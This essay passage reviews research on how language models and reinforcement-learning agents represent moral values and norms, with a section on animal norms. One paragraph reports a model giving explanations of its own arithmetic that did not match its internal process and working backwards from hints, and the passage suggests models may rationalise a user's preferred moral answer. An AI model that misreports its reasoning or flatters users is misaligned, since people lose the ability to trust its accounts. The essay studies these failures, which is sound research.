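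In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compared morality with other kinds of value, which most of this research does not do. They gave 14 models pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs were about morality, and others were about manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

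The researchers focused on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. They had already identified ten heads in each model that seemed specialised for morality. If they were, these heads should have contributed more to moral answers than to answers about rudeness or imprudence.

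| Test of the ten heads | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on other normative pairs, with "morally" in the prompt | 1.00 |
| The same ratio without "morally" | 0.90 |
| Drop in the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios when researchers removed the heads | 37–39% |
| The same drop for ten heads chosen at random | 1–3% |

The attention heads mattered a great deal for morality, but no more than they did for manners. They mattered almost as much for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. The models seem to use one general system to evaluate things that concern people. This system cannot simply be a response to the word "morally", because the models relied on it even when the prompt included no request for a judgement.

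Other components did respond mainly to that word. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler features, to find features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Most of these features detected "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. A researcher who compared only moral and neutral prompts could easily have mistaken them for representations of moral concepts.

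The models still distinguished between kinds of norm. Their answers to what a pair was "a matter of" matched the human annotators' 81 to 92% of the time. But removing the internal direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. Yu and colleagues found separate directions for care and loyalty. Both findings can be true if models represent the kind of norm but rely mostly on a common system to reach a verdict.

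A common system wouldn't make a model's values less real, since psychologists still disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement. The bigger limitation is that the models studied are all far less capable than the leading models of 2026. The largest that Liga and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters.

### The same dilemma in other words

Translation often changes a model's moral answers, though it should make little difference if the model's values are abstract. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave 19 models dilemmas in 107 languages about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car had to spare one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. One large Llama model's answers gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino, but always favoured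 humans in the other languages. Most models did not do systematically worse in languages with fewer speakers.

Some of this variation may have little to do with translation. Jin and colleagues also wrote five paraphrases of each question and tested two models in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed 75.9% of the time. Coin tosses would agree that much 37.5% of the time, so the models' answers were far from random, but they still depended considerably on wording. A model whose answers change with the phrasing of an English question will also change some answers when the question is translated. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to compare translations with paraphrases of the same dilemmas.

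The human answers came from an online experiment that illustrated each dilemma with a picture, while the models received only text. Amit and Greene's work suggests that mental images influence people's judgements, so the pictures could explain part of the difference between people's answers and the models' answers. Jin and colleagues left images to future research. Showing a model the same scene as a picture and as a written description would directly test whether its answer depends on words.

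In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with the reasons the models wrote for them. They tested 13 models in six languages. The models' agreement with native speakers' judgments of dilemmas was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The reasons varied less. In one of the better models, they were mainly about consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty was more prominent.

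This looks like a common way of reasoning that produces different verdicts. The concept view might allow for that if the model understands some languages less well. But the analysis covered only one model's reasons, and another AI model classified them. Models may also have learned a standard style of moral explanation during fine-tuning and translated it into other languages.

Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to training text and found only about 3% verbatim overlap. The models were therefore not copying moral opinions. They could still be combining familiar patterns into new sentences, which is a more sophisticated version of the word-pattern view.

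A model's moral judgment should sometimes change with the wording of a case, because even a small change can add a morally relevant fact, for example that the man who took a bicycle thought it was his own. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how much a change in context alters the probability that a model will choose to break a moral rule, and uses steering to control this sensitivity. Ideally, a model would respond to the man's mistake but not to whether the story says the bicycle was "taken" or "removed".

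### Does written reasoning change the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can vary the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the question. This would be difficult with bilingual people, who may silently switch back to their native language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in either the same language or the other one.

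Suppose a model condemns the person telling the story at these rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40% | 30% |
| Story in Chinese | 42% | 34% |

Switching the language of the reasoning changes the rate by 10 points for the English stories and 8 for the Chinese ones, an average of 9. Switching the language of the story changes it by 2 and 4 points, an average of 3. In the real data, the averages were 7.2 points for the language of reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the story.

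So the written reasoning, or something that changes along with it, affects the verdict. If the model's answer had been fixed before it began to write, the language of the reasoning should have made little difference. But the prompts included statements like "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". The verdict might have changed because the model was imitating such a person's opinions, rather than because Chinese words led its reasoning to a different conclusion. The experiment also compared reasoning in two languages, without comparing either to no reasoning.

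Written reasoning can affect an answer without being an accurate account of how the model reached it. When Claude added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found two parallel processes, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one. On a harder problem, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. On an easier problem, its written steps did match its internal activity.

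These were problems in arithmetic and trigonometry, but a user's opinion could act as a hint in a moral problem. Someone who asks whether they were right to throw out their brother usually makes clear which answer they want. Li and colleagues found that models condemned the narrators of dilemmas from an online forum 39.6% of the time on average, while the forum's users had condemned 53.6% of them. The models may have started from the narrator's preferred answer and generated reasons for it, or they may just be more lenient than the forum's users. Researchers could test this by having a third person tell the same story and by checking whether the steps in the model's explanation occur inside the model.

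A model taught values through reasons could learn to write excellent moral explanations that have little influence on its actions, much as people with frontotemporal dementia can often state a rule they go on to break. Researchers therefore also have to test how the model acts in situations unlike those in its training. Anthropic's researchers describe training that reduced misconduct in one set of tests but made no difference in separate audits.

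### Patterns of words or abstract concepts?

The concept view better explains the steering results, because a direction found in Chinese text should not affect answers in Arabic if the model has learned only which Chinese words go together. The word-pattern view more easily explains why paraphrases change answers and why some apparently moral features respond mainly to the word "morally".

Models seem to form some concepts that different languages share, but the wording of a problem probably influences which concepts become active and how much each affects the answer. Something similar may happen when people read a dilemma in a foreign language.

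Researchers could test this account with one of Li and colleagues' dilemmas, in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. Researchers could copy the model's internal activity from the end of the English story into the Chinese version, before the reasoning starts. They could then compare its Chinese answers with and without the copied activity. If the model condemned the parents with the copied activity, the two texts must have activated different concepts, or the same ones to different degrees. If it still supported them, the difference probably arises later, as the model writes its reasons.

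Another test would be to teach a model a new value using only English documents and then observe its behaviour in Swahili. If the model learned the value as an abstract concept, it should also act on it in Swahili, provided it understands the language well, whereas if it learned a pattern of English words, most of the improvement should disappear in Swahili.

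## Agents that learn norms without language

Language models learn their values from text, but researchers have also built AI agents that learn to cooperate, follow rules and punish rule-breakers without processing any words. These reinforcement-learning agents learn which actions to take from numerical rewards. They are mainly evidence about norm compliance, because none of them has to judge an act or give a reason.

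### A value made of numbers

A "value" in such an agent could mean its reward, its estimates or its policy. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a formula the programmer chooses. The agent learns from these rewards to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in the long run. Its policy is how it chooses actions, such as always taking the one with the highest estimate.

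*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore earns a player one extra point in that round, whatever the partner does.

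Suppose an agent plays repeatedly with a partner who always cooperates. The agent earns 4 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and each point is worth 10% less for every round the agent has to wait for it. Defecting every time is then worth 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 points, and cooperating every time is worth 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 points. If the programmer subtracts 5 points whenever the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, each such defection earns 4 − 5 = −1, so the agent does best by cooperating every time.

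| | Cooperate now, then do whatever is best | Defect now, then do whatever is best | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39 | 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40 | Defect |
| Penalty of 5 | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26 | Cooperate |

Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect, because 1 point is all the agent gains by defecting.

The agent learns this from experience. It starts with every estimate at zero. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward plus 0.9 times its highest estimate for the next round. If it moves 1% of the way each time, cooperating in the first round raises the estimate for cooperation from 0 to 0.03, while a first betrayal lowers the estimate for betrayal from 0 to −0.01. With enough practice at both actions, the estimates approach 30 for cooperation and 26 for betrayal.

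Cooperation alone is weak evidence that an agent has a moral reward. If the partner copies the agent's previous move, an agent that always defects earns only 22 points, even with no moral penalty, because the partner defects from the second round on. An agent that always cooperates earns 30, so a selfish agent should cooperate too.

### Moral rewards in simple agents

Tennant and colleagues left the game's points out of their rule-following agent's reward. The agent lost 5 points for betraying a partner who had just cooperated and got zero otherwise. Other agents were rewarded for the two players' combined points, for cooperating with anyone, for equal scores, or for a mixture of cooperation and equality. The researchers paired these agents with each other and with a selfish agent for 10,000 rounds at a time, and repeated each pairing 100 times.

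By the end of training in the prisoner's dilemma, all the moral agents except the one rewarded for equality cooperated with every partner. The selfish agent exploited these cooperators in every run. When two equality agents played each other, both defected in half the runs. Mutual defection (2–2) is as equal as mutual cooperation (3–3), so it earned them the full reward. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate.

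The rule-following agent cooperated even with a selfish partner, which is odd because its rule only penalised betraying a cooperator. After the partner had defected, neither action earned any reward, so the agent's estimates of their value should have stayed at exactly zero. It may have cooperated, and so looked forgiving, only because of how the program breaks ties.

### A language model with a similar reward

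In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, used a similar reward to train a small language model. The model played the prisoner's dilemma by answering with the label of an action, and was penalised 3 points for betraying a partner who had just cooperated. This study and their earlier work come closest to a matched comparison between an agent that learned from language and one that did not.

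| | Simple agents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the game | All estimates at zero | Already trained on text |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | 5 | 3 |
| Result in the prisoner's dilemma | The rule-following agent always cooperated | It learned moral strategies, and could unlearn selfish ones when the reward changed |
| Other games | Learned two others, each from scratch | Some strategies carried over to four new games |
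| Swapping the labels of the actions | Not tested | The learned behaviour failed |

The transfer to new games suggests the model learned something more general than how to play one game. But its failure when the labels were swapped suggests it had partly learned to prefer a particular label, whatever the label meant. A person who had learned not to betray a partner would have little trouble if "action 1" and "action 2" were swapped.

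The comparison can't show that language made the difference. The two studies used different payoffs, opponents and learning methods, and the simple agents never had a chance to apply what they had learned to a new game. The agents were also tiny. Each saw only the two players' previous moves, which gives four possible situations and eight estimates in all, so it could not detect that it was playing a new game. A fairer test would take a large network without language that receives the payoffs as numbers, train it on the prisoner's dilemma, and then try it on the same four new games as the language model.

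### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

In a richer experiment, agents had to learn to enforce rules as well as follow them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed groups of eight agents in a two-dimensional world with berries of many colours. The agents saw only coloured pixels and started with no concept of a rule or a punishment. Each berry earned 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point for every further berry.

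Agents could also zap each other with a beam. This normally cost the attacker 20 points and the target 35. But when an agent ate a forbidden berry, it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever zapped it then gained 15 points. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- **No rules:** No berry was forbidden.
- **Important rule:** The poisonous berry was forbidden.
- **Silly rule:** The poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both forbidden.

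Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries by the time it took effect. They learned to avoid it under both sets of rules, and the groups earned more in total even after subtracting what they lost through punishment.

Groups with the silly rule did better for a while than groups with only the important one. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found higher group rewards in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They attribute this to the second forbidden berry, which produced more offenders early on and so gave the agents more practice at punishing. Faster punishment then made it easier to learn which berries to avoid.

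The order in which the agents learned supports this. They first stopped zapping innocent agents, then got better at zapping offenders, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. Among groups with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not statistically reliable in groups with the silly rule (−0.39, p = 0.15).

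The researchers also tested agents alone in an empty room with one berry. Agents trained under a rule tended to avoid the forbidden berry even with nobody there to punish them. Learning was switched off during these tests, so the agents could not have discovered that eating the berry no longer led to punishment, and their avoidance does not establish that they had something like a conscience. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes between following a norm for its own sake and following it to avoid punishment, and suggests measuring how much compliance depends on outside rewards. To do that here, researchers would have to leave learning on and see how long the agents kept avoiding the harmless berry.

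The experiment shows that agents can learn to comply with and enforce rules without language, but not that they can invent them, because the researchers chose the forbidden berries and built in the reward for punishing offenders. The colour change also marked offenders publicly, which people often do with words. Köster and colleagues compare it to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful and ordinary citizens then punished the offender. Without such a signal, an agent that had not seen the offence would have no way to find out about it.

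### Do animals have norms?

Nobody programmed a reward for punishing into chimpanzees, so they are a better test of whether norms can arise without language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) reviews the evidence, including these examples:

- Researchers taught groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either pink or blue corn. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched colours, although both kinds were available.
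- Two female chimpanzees joined a zoo group whose females walked with crossed arms, which is an inefficient way to walk. One adopted the walk and later seemed better integrated than the other.
- Captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of chimpanzees hunting monkeys.

All three findings have other explanations. The monkeys may have copied the locals because local animals usually know what is good to eat. The chimpanzee that crossed her arms may have been more sociable to begin with, and two animals are too few to tell. Looking longer could reflect surprise or interest instead of disapproval, as it could in infants.

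Many researchers look for third-party punishment, in which a bystander punishes an offence against somebody else. A victim may retaliate because it dislikes being robbed, but a bystander has less of a personal grievance. According to *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024), chimpanzees will punish another chimpanzee for stealing from them. But researchers could not get them to collapse a tray to keep a thief from food stolen from another chimpanzee. Reports of chimpanzees impartially breaking up fights are some evidence on the other side.

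The clearest case may be the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger fish but prefers to eat their mucus, which harms them. Male cleaners chase females that eat the mucus. The male isn't an entirely neutral bystander, however, since he may lose a meal if the larger fish swims away.

Fitzpatrick (2020) argues in *Chimpanzee normativity* that there is already strong prima facie evidence for social norms in chimpanzees. That seems a little generous, because there is better evidence that chimpanzees object to how others treat them than that they hold each other to a common rule.

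### Following a rule nobody has stated

Kristin Andrews, Evan Westra and colleagues think that much of this dispute wrongly starts from the mental abilities that norms require. Researchers disagree about what goes on in people's minds when they follow norms, so it makes little sense to rule out animals for lacking one proposed ability. They suggest identifying norms by what happens in a group. On their account, a norm is a pattern of behaviour that members conform to because others reward conformity or punish deviation, even if nobody states the rule or represents it mentally.

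People, too, often follow norms they cannot state. They stand a certain distance apart in conversation and back away from someone who comes too close, though few could say what the right distance is. Participants in Cushman and colleagues' study likewise made moral distinctions they could not explain.

One objection is that the definition includes too much. When Mormon crickets swarm, they eat those that don't keep marching. Marching is therefore a pattern maintained by punishment, but few people would call it a social norm. Andrews and colleagues accept that the crickets have a social norm, arguing that norms can rest on very simple or very complex psychology.

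Köster and colleagues' agents also meet this definition, and in one way the evidence is better for them than for chimpanzees, because the agents didn't learn to avoid the poison when the researchers removed the punishment in the condition without rules. But if both crickets and these agents have norms, having norms is little evidence that a creature can make a moral judgement. The argument supports the claim that norm compliance doesn't need language, but it doesn't show whether a creature without language can think that another has acted wrongly.

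Enforcing norms may be just as simple. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that people and other animals often react badly to unfamiliar behaviour because unexpected events are unpleasant. An animal could therefore drive away a nonconformist without any idea that the other animal had broken a rule. Language also allows what *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* calls "commentary". A growl can express "I do not like your behavior", but it is harder to see how it could express "Your behavior is inappropriate".

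### Four differences between agents with and without language

The experiments directly test only some of the differences between language models and agents without language. The other differences either follow from how the agents work or are inferences rather than experimental results.

| | Language models | Agents without language |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a value | Shown in general, but not tested for the rule against betrayal | Impossible by design |
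| Applying it to new situations | Shown for some new games, but not when labels changed | Shown for a single berry in an empty room |
| Correction by argument | Inferred | Impossible by design |
| Saying one thing and doing another | Shown for explanations of arithmetic, inferred for moral conduct | Impossible by design, though conduct can differ from what the programmer intended |

**Stating a value.** Language models can answer questionnaires about their values, but Tennant and colleagues told theirs not to explain its choices, so we don't know whether it could have stated the rule it had just learned. An agent that cannot state its values may still be easier to understand than one that can. Anyone can read all eight estimates in one of Tennant and colleagues' simple agents, whereas a language model's account of itself may be wrong. Larger networks lack this advantage, so Köster and colleagues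 had to test their agents in empty rooms, much as psychologists test animals.

Language should help an agent apply a value in new situations, because a word such as "betrayal" can connect a card game with a broken promise. Transfer to four other games supports this only modestly, because those games also have few actions and numerical payoffs. A model can also behave differently in quite similar games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 played a game about contributing to a common fund and adapted to an opponent that always defected, but in the prisoner's dilemma it defected whatever its opponent did.

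Köster and colleagues' agents could use the same skill to punish breaches of either rule, because offenders looked the same whichever rule they broke. Avoiding a berry was specific to its colour, so if the researchers had turned the poisonous berry orange, the agents would probably have had to learn to avoid it again.

If everyone agreed that the harmless berry should no longer be forbidden, someone could tell a language model this and explain why. An agent without language would have to eat the berry and find that nobody punished it. If the agent always took the action with the highest estimated value, it might never try the berry and so never learn that the norm had changed.

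Reading an argument doesn't change a language model's parameters, however. The model may act on the argument for the rest of a conversation and return to its old behaviour in the next one. Tennant and colleagues corrected their selfish model by changing its reward, not by giving it arguments. A model that responds to good arguments may also respond to bad ones. To test this, researchers could give a model trained against betrayal a good reason for an exception, such as that the partner had asked it to defect, and a bad one, such as the day of the week. A model that can be corrected by argument should make an exception only for the good reason.

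Training on text can also cause errors. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses agents whose rewards depend on norms learned from texts such as children's stories. Such agents could keep following norms that people have since abandoned.

An agent without language can't be a hypocrite, because it makes no claims about how it will act. A language model, however, might condemn betrayal and then betray its partner. Many tests would miss this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they mainly checked whether models agreed with human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Researchers could ask Tennant and colleagues' model, before and after training, whether betrayal is acceptable, to see whether the reward changed what the model says or only how it plays.

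### Why these agents are not like people with aphasia

The agents differ from people with global aphasia in that they never had language. SA and GS used language for decades before their strokes, and may have learned many of their norms through it, such as waiting their turn. An agent that avoids a forbidden berry must have learned to do so some other way.

The agents are closer to the deaf homesigners in Nicaragua, who grew up without a full language. Even that comparison is loose, because families and human emotions give homesigners many ways to learn about right and wrong that a program rewarded with points lacks. An agent's failures are also hard to interpret. If one of Tennant and colleagues' simple agents could not apply its rule to a new game, it might have failed because it had only eight numbers to work with, not because it lacked language.

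A better artificial model of aphasia would start with an agent trained on both written explanations and rewards. Researchers would then disable its ability to process text and see whether it still applied its values in new games shown only as pictures. They would compare it with an equally large agent that had learned the same games from rewards alone. If the first agent did better, language would have helped it learn values that it could then apply without text.

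Human language also shaped the agents that didn't process language. Tennant and colleagues based their agents' reward formulas on written moral philosophy, including Kant's and Aristotle's, and Köster and colleagues decided which berries were forbidden. These experiments show that an agent can learn a norm without language once somebody has specified what counts as breaking it, but they can't show how a group without language would develop its own norm. Studying animals could show this, which is a good reason to find out whether chimpanzees have norms.
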